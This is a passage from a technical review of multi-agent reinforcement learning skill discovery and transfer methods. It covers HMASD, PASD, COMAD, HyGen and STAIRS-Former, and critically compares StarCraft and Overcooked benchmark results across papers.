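$$\mathbf{z}_t \sim \pi_C(\mathbf{z} \mid s_t) \ \text{ if } t \text{ is a multiple of } k, \qquad \mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{z}_{t-1} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

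In HMASD, a coordinator assigns each agent a skill every $k$ steps. If $k$ is unlimited, the coordinator assigns skills only once, at the start, and the agents then act without further instruction. Removing that first assignment as well gives ordinary decentralised execution. At $k = 1$, the coordinator assigns skills at every step, but each agent still turns its skill into an action. This equals full central control only if each skill is a single action, and the coordinator must then choose from an enormous number of joint actions.

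Lee and colleagues support their case with an idea from game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. Their example has $N$ identical agents and $N$ lanes. An agent alone in its lane earns the team 1 point, and every agent in a shared lane costs it $c$ points. Agents that cannot communicate or tell themselves apart do best, if they all follow the same rule, by choosing lanes at random. Each is then alone with probability $(1-1/N)^{N-1}$. With $c = 1$, the results are:

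| Agents and lanes | Chance that an agent is alone | Expected team reward at random | Reward with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 41% | −0.9 | 5 |
| 12 | 38% | −2.8 | 12 |

The coordinator avoids every collision by giving each agent a different lane. But numbered agents can earn the full reward without a coordinator if agent 1 always takes lane 1, agent 2 lane 2 and so on, which is also an equilibrium. The large gap is therefore weaker evidence for a coordinator than it looks. Because the team shares one reward, the best fixed plan is always as good as the best plan a mediator could draw at random. Identical agents need help here only because they have no difference they can use to decide who takes which lane, whereas marines usually stand in different places and can often use their positions to decide.

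Lee and colleagues accept that fixed numbers solve this version. Their main argument is about information, so they extend the game by changing the correct assignment every 25 steps and letting only the coordinator see the change. Four agents play for 200 steps. With $k = 10$, a change at step 25 goes uncorrected until step 30. With $k$ above 25, the coordinator misses some changes altogether. An operator should therefore set $k$ by how fast conditions change, and send signals more often only if the gain justifies the extra communication.

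This game is the only experiment in the position paper, and its coordinator is given the correct assignment. A real coordinator would have to learn the assignment from a complicated state, and to be useful for transfer it would also have to work for new team sizes. CORD, whose central controller assigns roles at run time, provides some evidence on new team sizes, but only for teams one unit outside the training range.

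One objection to deploying a central coordinator is that it may respond too slowly for a robot that is about to collide. Lee and colleagues answer that the coordinator sends only high-level signals and leaves immediate decisions to the agents. Warehouse fleets already work this way, with a central planner assigning tasks and routes while each robot handles its own movement. The coordinator can also work from delayed or summarised data, although old data may still produce a wrong assignment. A more efficient design would send a signal only when keeping an outdated assignment is expected to do more harm than issuing a new one.

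A coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it stops sending signals, agents can keep their last skill or return to a decentralised policy. In one setting of the four-agent game, losing the coordinator reduced the total reward from 670 to 432, and teams that had relied on frequent signals lost more. Corrupted signals are a harder problem, because an agent that trusts the coordinator will follow a bad order. Lee and colleagues generally assume a trustworthy coordinator and offer no guarantee against corrupted signals.

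Agents could instead learn to send one another messages. Lee and colleagues argue that a learned protocol often depends on the particular agents that learned it, which is a serious drawback when the team is about to grow. Where there is no reliable channel, Lee and colleagues would also keep decentralised execution, and the operator still needs local-global alignment or a method such as SD-CQL.

### Partners that nobody can assign

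Central assignment is also impossible when one teammate is a person or another organisation's robot, because that teammate has no skill code for a coordinator to set. Local-global alignment doesn't help either, because even the full state doesn't contain the teammate's plans.

*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) studies this case in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup. Its method, PASD, has one policy that picks a skill and another that turns it into actions. A learned termination function gives the probability of ending the skill at each step, so the skills are options in the sense of Sutton and colleagues. An agent can drop a skill as soon as its partner changes course, without waiting for a fixed interval to end.

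During training, the agent plays with 16 simulated partners of different styles and abilities. It earns a larger bonus reward when moments from these games look alike under the same skill, even with different partners, and look different under different skills. Ahmad and colleagues say this makes skills consistent across similar partners and distinct across dissimilar ones, but the bonus does not measure how similar two partners are. Any adaptation to a partner has to come from the policy that picks the skills, which has a memory and can learn to recognise a partner's habits.

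Each delivered soup is worth 20 points. The table gives average scores in the five kitchens, with new simulated partners and with 19 people. FCP trains a single policy without skills on the same pool of partners, and HiPT is an earlier skill-based method:

| Kitchen | Simulated partners: PASD | Simulated partners: best other method | People: PASD | People: HiPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 166 | 138 (FCP) | 118 | 80 |
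| Asymmetric Advantages | 146 | 91 (FCP) | 198 | 136 |
| Coordination Ring | 101 | 96 (HiPT) | 60 | 46 |
| Counter Circuit | 57 | 51 (FCP) | 63 | 40 |
| Forced Coordination | 47 | 37 (FCP) | 35 | 20 |

With simulated partners, PASD's lead is large in the first two kitchens and small in the others, where it is often close to the variation between groups of partners. FCP beat HiPT in four of the five kitchens, so skills alone are no advantage, and practice with varied partners may matter as much as skills do.

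The results with human partners need more caution. The researchers report gains of 22% to 47% over HiPT, but the averages in their table work out to gains of 30% to 75%. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), by the same three researchers, tests a second method, IAD, which rewards each skill for producing different actions from the others. All ten of its average scores with people, including HiPT's, match PASD's table to the nearest whole number, even though the study had 24 participants and a different method. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, so the two tables shouldn't count as independent evidence. The simulated results do differ between the methods, and IAD performs about as well as PASD.

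Both methods were trained and tested in the same five kitchens, so the results show adaptation to a new partner. It is still unknown whether the same skills would help in a new kitchen.

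## Adding skills from new tasks and new interaction

ODIS, HiSSD and SD-CQL assume the recordings of all source tasks are available at once. An operator is more likely to receive them one task at a time, for example 3m, then 5m6m, then 9m10m, and may no longer have the old recordings when new ones arrive. Researchers call such a sequence a task stream, and learning from it continual learning.

The simplest approach is fine-tuning, training the same networks further on each new dataset. On 5m6m, the loss depends only on how well the encoder and decoder reconstruct 5m6m actions, so it does not penalise changes in what the codes do in 3m. Suppose code B meant "retreat" in 3m and the 5m6m recordings contain few retreats. The encoder can start using B for a second kind of attack, and a wounded marine that picks B in 3m will then attack. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic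 forgetting.

Freezing the encoder and decoder avoids forgetting but prevents the model from learning new skills. Four codes learned from even fights would have to cover every uneven fight that follows. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the problem with data that cluster around −2 and 2, which stand for two ways of acting. A model with a single centre places it at 0, where there are few data points, while a model with two free centres finds both clusters. Similarly, a policy with too few skills can blend two tactics into one that nobody in the recordings used.

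### Scoring a team on a stream

The table shows made-up win rates for a team that learns three tasks in turn by fine-tuning:

| | 3m | 5m6m | 9m10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on 3m | 95% | 20% | 10% |
| After further training on 5m6m | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| After further training on 9m10m | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average during training on this task | 70% | 55% | 60% |
| Same average for a policy starting from scratch | 70% | 40% | 45% |

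Backward transfer is the change in a task's score between the end of its own training and the end of the stream. Here it is 40 − 95 = −55 points for 3m and −20 for 5m6m, an average of −37.5. Forgetting is negative backward transfer, but the value can also be positive if later training improves an earlier task.

Forward transfer, the difference between the last two rows, measures how much earlier training speeds up learning. The team gains nothing on 3m and 15 points on each of the other tasks, an average of 10. Zero-shot transfer is the team's performance on a task before training on it, which is a 20% win rate on 5m6m.

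Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Quadruped Robots Coordination via Semantic Skill Discovery*, trained simulated teams of one to three robot dogs on 14 box-pushing tasks in sequence. Fine-tuning ended with an average success rate of 68%, with a forward transfer of +9 points and a backward transfer of −32 points.

Forgetting can do more damage in a team than in a single agent, because one agent's forgetting can break a convention its teammates rely on. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for continual multi-agent learning, reports that cooperation becomes harder to retain with more agents, harder tasks and changing partners. The results of its comparisons between methods could also change as the task sequences grew longer.

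### COMAD: reusing a head or adding one

COMAD (Continual Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery), Xiao and colleagues' 2026 method, lets the skill library grow. It has a shared feature extractor, made of a transformer followed by a recurrent network, and several sets of output heads. Each set holds an action decoder, a local skill encoder and a density estimator, and each head is a small network of about 10,000 parameters. The earlier method MACPro, described in *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), also adds policy heads to a shared extractor, but it learns by acting in the environment rather than from recordings.

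When data for a new task arrive, COMAD first checks whether the states resemble those from earlier tasks. Each old head has a density estimator trained to distinguish the states in that head's data from copies with random noise added, so it gives high scores to states like those it trained on. COMAD averages each estimator's scores over the new data. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, COMAD reuses the corresponding head for the new task. Otherwise, it adds a new head.

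Xiao and colleagues set the threshold at 8 for most environments. On a stream of eight marine maps with expert recordings, the decisions were:

| New task | Highest score | Decision | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | none | add a head | 1 |
| 4m | 8.56 | reuse the head from 3m | 1 |
| 10m | 5.83 | add a head | 2 |
| 12m | 9.34 | reuse the head from 10m | 2 |
| 5m6m | 4.62 | add a head | 3 |
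| 7m8m | 8.07 | reuse the head from 5m6m | 3 |
| 9m10m | 6.47 | add a head | 4 |
| 13m15m | 5.53 | add a head | 5 |

The groups make tactical sense, though 7m8m passed the threshold only narrowly. A higher threshold makes reuse rarer and the library larger. The paper's appendix states the opposite in one place, which contradicts the algorithm. Reusing a head also means training it further, so training on 4m can overwrite parts of what the head learned from 3m. Separate heads prevent this only between groups of tasks.

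All heads depend on the shared extractor, so COMAD penalises moving its weights away from the values they had after the first task. This gives the first task unusual influence. When Xiao and colleagues tried four task orders in the marine stream, the final average stayed between 93% and 97%. In cooperative navigation, it ranged from 78 for the easy-to-hard order to 88 for an order that started with a medium-sized team.

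### How old skills guide the new policy

Training on each task has two halves. In the first, COMAD learns skills much as ODIS does, except that recorded actions with a higher estimated advantage count for more. In the second, the old heads also influence how much each action counts. The weight of a recorded action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$\exp\left(\frac{w}{\beta}A(o,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_k(s)\,\log \pi(a\mid\tau, z_k)\right), \qquad \Delta_k(s) = \frac{d_k(s)}{d_1(s) + \dots + d_m(s)}.$$

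Here $A$ is the agent's advantage, $w$ is its weight in the team's value, and $\pi(a \mid \tau, z_k)$ is the probability that the agent would choose $a$ with the skill from task $k$. The reusability score $\Delta_k$ depends on $d_k(s)$, the estimated density of state $s$ in the data for task $k$. The sum includes the current task $m$. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to its data. Xiao and colleagues multiply each task's density by its own constant, but they set every constant to 10, so the constants cancel out of the score.

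Suppose 3m and 5m6m are the old tasks and 9m10m is the current one. For one state, with made-up densities and probabilities:

| Task | Density | Reusability score | Probability of "attack" | Probability of "step back" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5m6m | 3 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 9m10m | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The factor for attacking is $0.5^{0.125} \times 0.8^{0.375} \times 0.4^{0.5} = 0.53$, and for stepping back it is 0.39. If both actions have the same advantage, a recorded attack counts about 1.4 times as much as a recorded step back. The new skill alone would have favoured stepping back, so the experience from 5m6m reverses the preference.

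The score approximates the solution to the harder problem of maximising performance on the new task while keeping performance on every old task above a limit. In the exact solution, each density also has a multiplier $\lambda_k$, which is zero whenever the new policy already keeps task $k$ safely above its limit. If 3m were safe in the example and the multiplier for 5m6m were 1, the scores would be 0, 3/7 and 4/7. Computing the multipliers requires accurate estimates of how the new policy would perform in the old battles, which are hard to get from recordings, so COMAD leaves the multipliers out and relies on familiarity alone.

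At test time, COMAD takes a few sample states from the battle and picks the head whose estimator scores them highest. Each agent then acts based on its own history. During training on 5m6m, the selected head won nearly 30% of battles in 7m8m, before training on 7m8m had begun.

### Results on nine streams

Xiao and colleagues tested nine task streams from five environments. In one, two agents must collect food whose location changes from task to task. In another, two to five agents cover landmarks. The battle streams have up to 20 units fighting 23, and in the last two streams a four-legged robot must run in different directions or with different legs disabled. Every task had 2,000 recorded episodes.

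The competitors included fine-tuning and a policy that restarted from scratch on each task. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, OWL adds a head for every task, and rehearsal keeps replaying 128 old episodes. ODIS learned its skill library on the first task and HiSSD on the first two, and both then kept that library. The scores are win rates or scaled returns out of 100, averaged over all streams and both expert and medium data:

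| Method | Final average | Forward transfer | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMAD | 64.3 | +13.3 | +10.0 |
| OWL | 59.8 | +9.0 | +7.3 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 47.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Rehearsal | 36.9 | −1.1 | −5.6 |
| From scratch | 30.1 | 0 | −19.2 |
| EWC | 28.4 | −2.7 | −16.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 25.3 | −5.1 | −17.8 |
| HiSSD | 19.4 | −15.7 | −5.0 |
| ODIS | 18.5 | −18.2 | −5.7 |

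ODIS and HiSSD forgot little because they had learned little. Their low scores are due more to the test than to the methods, which need several varied source tasks to find general skills. The test gave them only one or two small battles, which left them almost nothing to generalise from.

COMAD leads OWL by 4.5 points on average, and about four-fifths of that lead comes from three of the fifteen combinations of stream and data: food collection with medium data (27 points) and navigation with either kind (14 points each). On most of the others, the two score within a few points of each other. Giving conflicting tasks separate heads therefore accounts for most of the gain over fine-tuning, and deciding when to share a head adds a smaller amount. Plain methods can still do better when tasks are very alike, as in navigation with medium data, where fine-tuning scored 61 and COMAD 47.

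On the marine stream with expert data, COMAD's win rate averaged 94% over the eight maps. It must therefore have won at least 52% of its battles on 13m15m, even if it won every battle on the other seven maps. Zero-shot methods win almost nothing on 13m15m. COMAD did better because it had recordings of that map.

The backward transfer figures need some caution. The reported value for this marine stream is +31 points, but Xiao and colleagues' running averages for the same stream allow a gain of at most about 22. Their learning curves do show one clear improvement, with the win rate in 5m6m rising from about 60% to 80% while the team trained on 7m8m. Xiao and colleagues credit the shared extractor, although 7m8m also trained the head that 5m6m uses.

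Xiao and colleagues also removed COMAD's parts one at a time. In navigation, removing the skill encoders hurt performance the most. On the marine stream, removing them made only a small difference, and preventing the library from growing hurt the most. Replacing the reusability scores with equal weights mainly slowed learning of new marine maps. The separate heads therefore matter much more for marines than the skill codes inside them, perhaps because the recordings of a single map are simple enough to imitate without codes.

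### What familiarity leaves out

Xiao and colleagues name two main limits of COMAD. It requires the boundaries between tasks, which an operator with a continuous log of warehouse work may not know. It also uses state density as a proxy for the ideal gate, but an old skill is not always useful in a familiar state. For example, a robot that must run north starts in the same position as one that must run south, but needs a different skill.

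Density also does not capture how a task is organised. In *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026) argue that existing continual methods do not explicitly use a task's structure, such as the layout of a power grid or the target shape of a formation. They represent each task as a graph and show that forgetting also occurs in that setting.

### HyGen: mixing recordings with new battles

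COMAD can add skills only if someone has recorded the new task, and it learns from whatever quality of play the recording holds. HyGen, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, adds practice. Its first stage learns codes from recordings in the same way as ODIS. In the second stage, the team also fights new battles in simulators of the source tasks, and each training batch contains a share $R$ of recorded battles:

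$$R(t) = \max\left(0.1,\; 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{5000}\right),$$

where $t$ is the training step. (The formula printed in the paper rises with time, but the text and settings make clear that the share falls.) A batch has 32 battles. All of them are recorded at the start, about 18 at step 2,500, and only three from step 5,000 until the end at step 35,000. The recordings help most at the beginning, when the untrained policy would produce useless battles.

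The weight of the conservative penalty falls along with $R$. A learner that can try an overrated action will observe the poor result, so too strong a penalty would hinder learning. In tests with medium data, the falling share beat fixed shares of 20%, 50% and 80%, and the falling penalty beat both a fixed penalty and no penalty.

New battles give HyGen the chance to refine its decoder with actions that the recorded team never took. The table gives average win rates on unseen tasks, where none of the methods had trained:

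| Task set and recordings | ODIS | HiSSD | HyGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine-Hard, expert | 48% | 62% | 57% |
| Marine-Hard, medium | 35% | 47% | 53% |
| Stalker-Zealot, expert | 63% | 69% | 76% |
| Stalker-Zealot, medium | 25% | 17% | 46% |

HyGen's gain over ODIS is about twice as large with medium recordings as with expert ones. With medium marine data, the largest gain was in 12m, where the win rate rose from 36% to 82%. HyGen still did poorly on the hardest maps after training on the same data, winning 5% of its battles in 10m12m and 9% in 13m15m. The source tasks never gave the team two fewer marines than the enemy, so more practice in them could not teach it to fight at that disadvantage.

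HiSSD did better than HyGen on Marine-Hard with expert data, without using any new battles. Liu and colleagues, who made that comparison, report the best policy from each run, while Zhang and colleagues report the final one, so part of HiSSD's lead may come from choosing the best policy. With medium-quality data on mixed units, HyGen's 29-point lead is too large for such reporting differences to change which method did better.

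HyGen needs a working simulator for every source task. Training takes 10 to 14 hours on a machine with two graphics cards, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many new battles that includes, which an operator with real robots would want to know. Anyone who can simulate 3m, 5m6m and 9m10m can probably simulate 12m too, and could train there directly. HyGen makes most sense when only some tasks have a simulator, or when there are too many possible new tasks to train on each.

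### Practising in each new task

Conquer, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, trains on each new task as it arrives. A vision-language model describes the task from an image and a short text, and Conquer finds the stored skill with the most similar description. It copies that skill's adapter, which consists of an output head and a small set of extra weights for a frozen shared network, and trains the copy in the simulator. The old adapters stay frozen, so learning new tasks did not change performance on earlier ones (zero backward transfer). The robot dogs reached an average success rate of 96%.

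With the shared layers frozen, output heads alone reached only 87%, so a new task also needed changes inside the network. Starting each adapter from scratch gave 89%. Similar descriptions did not always mean similar physics, and one of the most useful skills for a hard three-dog task was not among the three closest matches. Practice also took a lot of simulation, with 98 million steps for each task with one or two dogs and 49 million for each task with three.

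Further training may at first make a working team worse. Wang, White and White (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* that many algorithms either lose performance early in online fine-tuning, as exploration overrides the policy learned offline, or hardly improve. Their method increases exploration only as measured performance allows. This caution matters more on a real robot fleet than in a simulator, where losing a battle does no damage.

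### Freezing, adding heads or gathering experience

Freezing the skills is the right first choice when the new task resembles the old ones, as 4m resembles 3m, because it requires no further skill training and cannot cause forgetting. Trying each existing code by hand in situations where the team loses will show whether the library is large enough. If one of the codes produces the right behaviour, only the coordination policy needs more training.

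If no code produces the right behaviour and the operator has good recordings of the new task, adding a head takes few extra resources. One head per task, as in OWL, is a sensible default for a short stream of dissimilar tasks. COMAD's density check is more useful when many tasks repeat with small changes. It needed only two heads in a navigation stream that went through the same four tasks twice. For a few nearly identical tasks, ordinary fine-tuning is worth trying first.

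Collecting new experience is worthwhile mainly when the recordings are mediocre or missing. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this practice should preserve whichever is stronger, the trained policy or the recorded data. The paper's predictions strongly matched the results in 45 of 63 cases and were the opposite of the results in three. On the medium recordings of Marine-Hard, ODIS did far better than the recorded team in 9m10m, so by this rule practice should change the policy slowly. In 5m6m, ODIS did slightly worse, so the recordings should stay in the training batches. Li and colleagues did not design the rule for skill libraries, so a small trial on one source task would be prudent.

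If an operator has several trained policies but can run only a limited number of further interactions, the policy that performs best now may not perform best after fine-tuning. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses those interactions to find the policy that will perform best once fine-tuned.

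## Testing transfer and finding what caused it

A high win rate on an unseen map shows that a policy transfers, but it doesn't show why. Each published method combines its skills with a particular network, a loss function and a rule for choosing which policy to report, and any of these can raise the score. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change one component at a time and hold the others at settings chosen before seeing any results.

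### A test procedure

Besides the source tasks, an experimenter needs validation tasks for choosing settings and test tasks that are not used to make any choices. The ODIS task sets have no validation tasks. When Wang and colleagues tuned ODIS for training on a single map, they reported its best set of results. This favored ODIS, but an operator who can't run test battles could not choose settings this way. The test tasks should include team sizes between those of the source tasks, sizes beyond them, and at least one new kind of difficulty, such as a second extra enemy.

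The next choice is which checkpoint, or copy of the policy saved during training, to report. Win rates rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next, so reporting the highest result inflates the score even when the policy isn't changing. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of winning each battle throughout training, and the experimenter tests 20 checkpoints with 32 battles each. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the best of the 20 will average about 66%. A policy that wins 99% of its battles gains almost nothing this way. Choosing the best checkpoint therefore inflates scores most for unstable methods and on maps of medium difficulty.

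The safe rule is to fix the number of training steps in advance and report the last checkpoint. Jeon and colleagues do this with 30,000 steps, except on Marine-Easy with medium-replay data, where they stop at 10,000 to limit overfitting on the small dataset. That reason is sensible, but an operator would have needed test battles to know when to stop.

Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Five is usual, and Wang and colleagues fight 32 battles per map with each, or 160 in total. At a true win rate of 50%, 160 battles leave an uncertainty of about four points. The differences between runs are often much larger. The number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

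$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, HiSSD's win rate in 12m varied by about 15 points between runs, so detecting a ten-point difference on that one map would take 35 runs of each method. Averages over many maps are steadier. SD-CQL's Marine-Hard average with expert data varied by about seven points, which reduces the requirement to eight runs.

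Every comparison needs two controls. Behaviour cloning on the same recordings shows how much copying alone achieves, and the same network with the same loss but no skills shows what the skills add. A policy trained directly on the test map is also useful as a ceiling. For example, COMAD must have won at least half its battles on 13m15m after training on recordings of that map, so the low transfer win rates there don't mean the map is unwinnable.

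### Different results on the same maps

Liu and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues both trained on expert recordings of Marine-Hard's three source maps and tested on its nine unseen ones. Only the former included cloning, and they took the better of two transformers on each map. The averages below come from their win rates for single maps:

| Results from | Method | Even battles (4m, 5m, 10m, 12m) | One extra enemy (7m8m, 8m9m, 10m11m) | Two extra enemies (10m12m, 13m15m) | All nine maps |
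|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cloning | 85.1% | 26.6% | 0.5% | 46.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | ODIS | 84.2% | 29.0% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | HiSSD | 93.1% | 56.2% | 7.9% | 61.9% |
| Jeon and colleagues | ODIS | 57.7% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Jeon and colleagues | HiSSD | 94.4% | 57.7% | 6.9% | 62.7% |
| Jeon and colleagues | STAIRS-Former | 99.2% | 49.4% | 3.1% | 61.2% |

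ODIS's score falls 16 points between the two papers, while HiSSD's rises one. The rule for choosing checkpoints is an obvious possible cause, because Liu and colleagues report the best policies. They also say they took the best score for each task, so the win rates in one column may come from different checkpoints rather than a single policy.

But the rule doesn't explain the whole pattern. Here are the same nine-map averages for all four kinds of recording:

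| Recordings | ODIS, Liu and colleagues | ODIS, Jeon and colleagues | HiSSD, Liu and colleagues | HiSSD, Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 47.5% | 31.3% | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| Medium | 34.5% | 34.5% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Medium-expert | 43.7% | 34.4% | 55.8% | 57.4% |
| Medium-replay | 42.5% | 27.0% | 48.1% | 43.6% |

If picking the best checkpoint had added 16 points to ODIS with expert data, it should have added something with medium data too, where the win rates leave plenty of room for lucky results, but the two medium averages are identical. The explanation could still hold if ODIS becomes unstable late in training on some datasets, and the spread between runs fits this idea. In 10m with expert data, ODIS won 93.8% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points in the earlier paper, and 43.1% with a standard deviation of 30.1 in the later one, so some of the later runs must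 have failed badly. Reporting results under both checkpoint-selection rules for the same runs would settle the question with little extra work.

The other possible cause is the rerun itself. Liu and colleagues' ODIS figures probably come from the original experiments, whereas Jeon and colleagues ran ODIS again, perhaps with different code, settings or versions of StarCraft. ODIS seems sensitive to such changes. When Jeon and colleagues gave it a second transformer layer, its average on Marine-Easy with expert data rose from 63% to 90%, but on Marine-Hard it stayed at about 40%.

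A third set of runs, by Wang and colleagues, makes the baselines look even less settled. These averages cover all twelve Marine-Hard maps with expert data:

| Method | Liu and colleagues (best policies) | Jeon and colleagues (final policies) | Wang and colleagues (final policies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 55.4% | not run | 64.8% |
| UPDeT-m | 20.1% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ODIS | 55.0% | 39.9% | 21.1% |
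| HiSSD | 68.2% | 69.7% | not run |
| SD-CQL | not run | not run | 63.7% |
| STAIRS-Former | not run | 68.4% | not run |

Cloning did nine points better in the third column than in the first, even though the first column shows results for the best policies. Selecting the best checkpoints can only favor the first column, so some other difference between the runs must account for at least nine points.

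On the nine unseen maps, HiSSD leads cloning by 15 points in Liu and colleagues' table. The better cloning transformer in Wang and colleagues' runs won 58% on those maps, which would cut the lead to four or five points. A comparison across papers is weak evidence, but the 15-point lead is also weak evidence for skills, because the baseline improved by nine points when someone else ran it.

### What the averages hide

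With expert data, HiSSD and STAIRS-Former won at least 98% of their battles in 5m and 10m. Both maps are unseen, but each is a source map without the enemy's advantage in numbers. 5m is 5m6m with one enemy removed, and 10m is 9m10m with one marine added to the learners' team. HiSSD won about 70% of its battles in 5m6m and at least 99% in 5m, so the unseen map was easier.

At the other extreme, no method in either Liu and colleagues' or Jeon and colleagues' paper won more than 16% of battles in 10m12m or 10% in 13m15m, whichever recordings it learned from. The only higher figure is SD-CQL's unsteady 20% in 10m12m. In 13m15m, HyGen, which also practises in the simulator, came closest to 10%, and the best purely offline result was HiSSD's 8.8%. STAIRS-Former's 0.6% with expert data equals one win in 160 battles.

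Since the strongest methods also win nearly every battle in 4m, only four of the nine maps can separate them:

| Unseen map, expert data | HiSSD | STAIRS-Former |
|---|---|---|
| 12m | 78.8% ± 14.6 | 99.4% ± 1.4 |
| 10m11m | 80.6% ± 18.9 | 87.5% ± 4.9 |
| 8m9m | 49.4% ± 11.6 | 35.6% ± 14.8 |
| 7m8m | 43.1% ± 15.4 | 25.0% ± 22.0 |

The two methods average 63% and 62% on these maps. STAIRS-Former did better in the larger battles and HiSSD in the two middle-sized ones, but with five runs each, only the gap in 12m is clearly larger than chance would produce.

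HiSSD's lead over cloning in Liu and colleagues' runs is also uneven. About ten of the 15 points come from the three maps with one extra enemy, almost five of them from 10m11m alone. On Stalker-Zealot's unseen maps, HiSSD led cloning by eight points with expert data and by three with medium-expert data. With medium-replay data the two tied, and with medium data HiSSD trailed by three. On 1s5z, which has fewer stalkers than any source map, cloning scored 46%, against 17% for HiSSD and 3% for ODIS.

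The ranking on a single map can also differ from the overall ranking. On 1s4z with medium-expert data, Jeon and colleagues measured 81% for STAIRS-Former, 58% for ODIS and 6% for HiSSD, although ODIS trails HiSSD on the Stalker-Zealot average for the same data.

### Transfer without a skill module

STAIRS-Former improves the transformer and its memory and has no skill codes at all. Its existence allows a direct challenge to the idea that skills are necessary. Jeon and colleagues also removed its three additions: the repeated attention layers (the spatial part), the two-speed memory (the temporal part) and token dropout. The table averages over all four kinds of recording:

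| Method | Source tasks, all sets | Unseen, Marine-Hard | Unseen, Marine-Easy | Unseen, Stalker-Zealot | Unseen, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRS-Former | 77.9% | 57.0% | 86.7% | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| No temporal part | 76.2% | 57.4% | 78.5% | 46.1% | 60.6% |
| No spatial part | 72.4% | 54.7% | 79.0% | 47.0% | 60.2% |
| No token dropout | 76.0% | 56.0% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 61.8% |
| Token dropout only | 69.0% | 54.1% | 78.0% | 44.0% | 58.7% |
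| None of the three | 69.6% | 40.1% | 79.7% | 39.7% | 53.2% |
| HiSSD | 64.8% | 52.7% | 79.8% | 31.5% | 54.7% |
| ODIS | 47.3% | 31.8% | 42.5% | 22.5% | 32.3% |

The full network beats HiSSD by nine points on unseen tasks. Without any of the additions, it comes within two points of HiSSD on those tasks, and the two are nearly equal across source and unseen tasks combined, at 57.3% and 57.2%. But HiSSD is 13 points ahead of the stripped network on Marine-Hard's unseen maps and eight points behind on Stalker-Zealot's.

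What remains after the stripping is close to an ordinary UPDeT. In a separate test, Jeon and colleagues trained UPDeT with a cloning term in place of UPDeT-m's conservative penalty, and its averages match those of the stripped network on all three task sets. The change of loss had a very large effect:

| All tasks, all recordings | UPDeT with the conservative penalty | UPDeT with a cloning term | ODIS |
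|---|---|---|---|
| Marine-Hard | 21.1% | 46.6% | 35.8% |
| Marine-Easy | 34.2% | 82.1% | 49.9% |
| Stalker-Zealot | 15.3% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

The cloning term added between 25 and 48 points, more than any skill module has added in a published comparison on these task sets. ODIS's wide lead over UPDeT-m may therefore come partly, perhaps mostly, from imitation rather than skills, since ODIS trains its decoder by imitation and UPDeT-m doesn't imitate at all.

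Token dropout can also improve transfer without skills. Added on its own to the stripped network, it raised the average on Marine-Hard's unseen maps by 14 points and on the source maps by only four, as expected if it helps particularly with new team sizes. However, it made no difference on Marine-Easy, and it added only one point on Marine-Hard when the other two parts were present, so the parts seem to have overlapping effects.

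These results don't isolate the effect of skills, because STAIRS-Former and HiSSD differ in their networks, memories and losses as well as in whether they have skill codes. Depth alone doesn't explain the gap between them. When Jeon and colleagues gave HiSSD two transformer layers, its average fell by about one point on both Marine-Hard and Stalker-Zealot and rose by four on Marine-Easy.

The test of sharper attention is less informative because it used the version of UPDeT-m with the conservative penalty, and a network limited mainly by its loss may not benefit from better attention. Forcing the network to concentrate its attention on fewer tokens raised its average from 23.5% to 25.0%, and forcing it harder lowered the average to 19.0%.

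### Removing skills from one method

The opposite evidence comes from HiSSD's ablation, in which Liu and colleagues removed the common skills and kept the rest of the method. The earlier comparison covered only unseen maps. Adding the source maps shows how much of the benefit is specific to transfer:

| Recordings | Gain from common skills, source maps | Gain from common skills, unseen maps |
|---|---|---|
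| Expert | 3.8 points | 15.4 points |
| Medium | 3.2 points | 10.2 points |
| Medium-expert | 8.2 points | 10.4 points |
| Medium-replay | 0.8 points | 3.7 points |

The gain is larger on unseen maps with every kind of recording, which is good evidence that something in the removed part helps transfer. With expert data, some of the difference arises because results on 3m and 9m10m are already close to 100% and can't improve much.

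It is less clear that the skill itself is responsible. Removing the common skills also removes the planner that produces them, including its encoder, its next-state prediction and its weighting of good steps. Predicting the next state could teach the network useful features even if the decoder received no code. The reduced method also keeps its task-specific codes, so the experiment compares two kinds of skill with one and doesn't test the method without skills.

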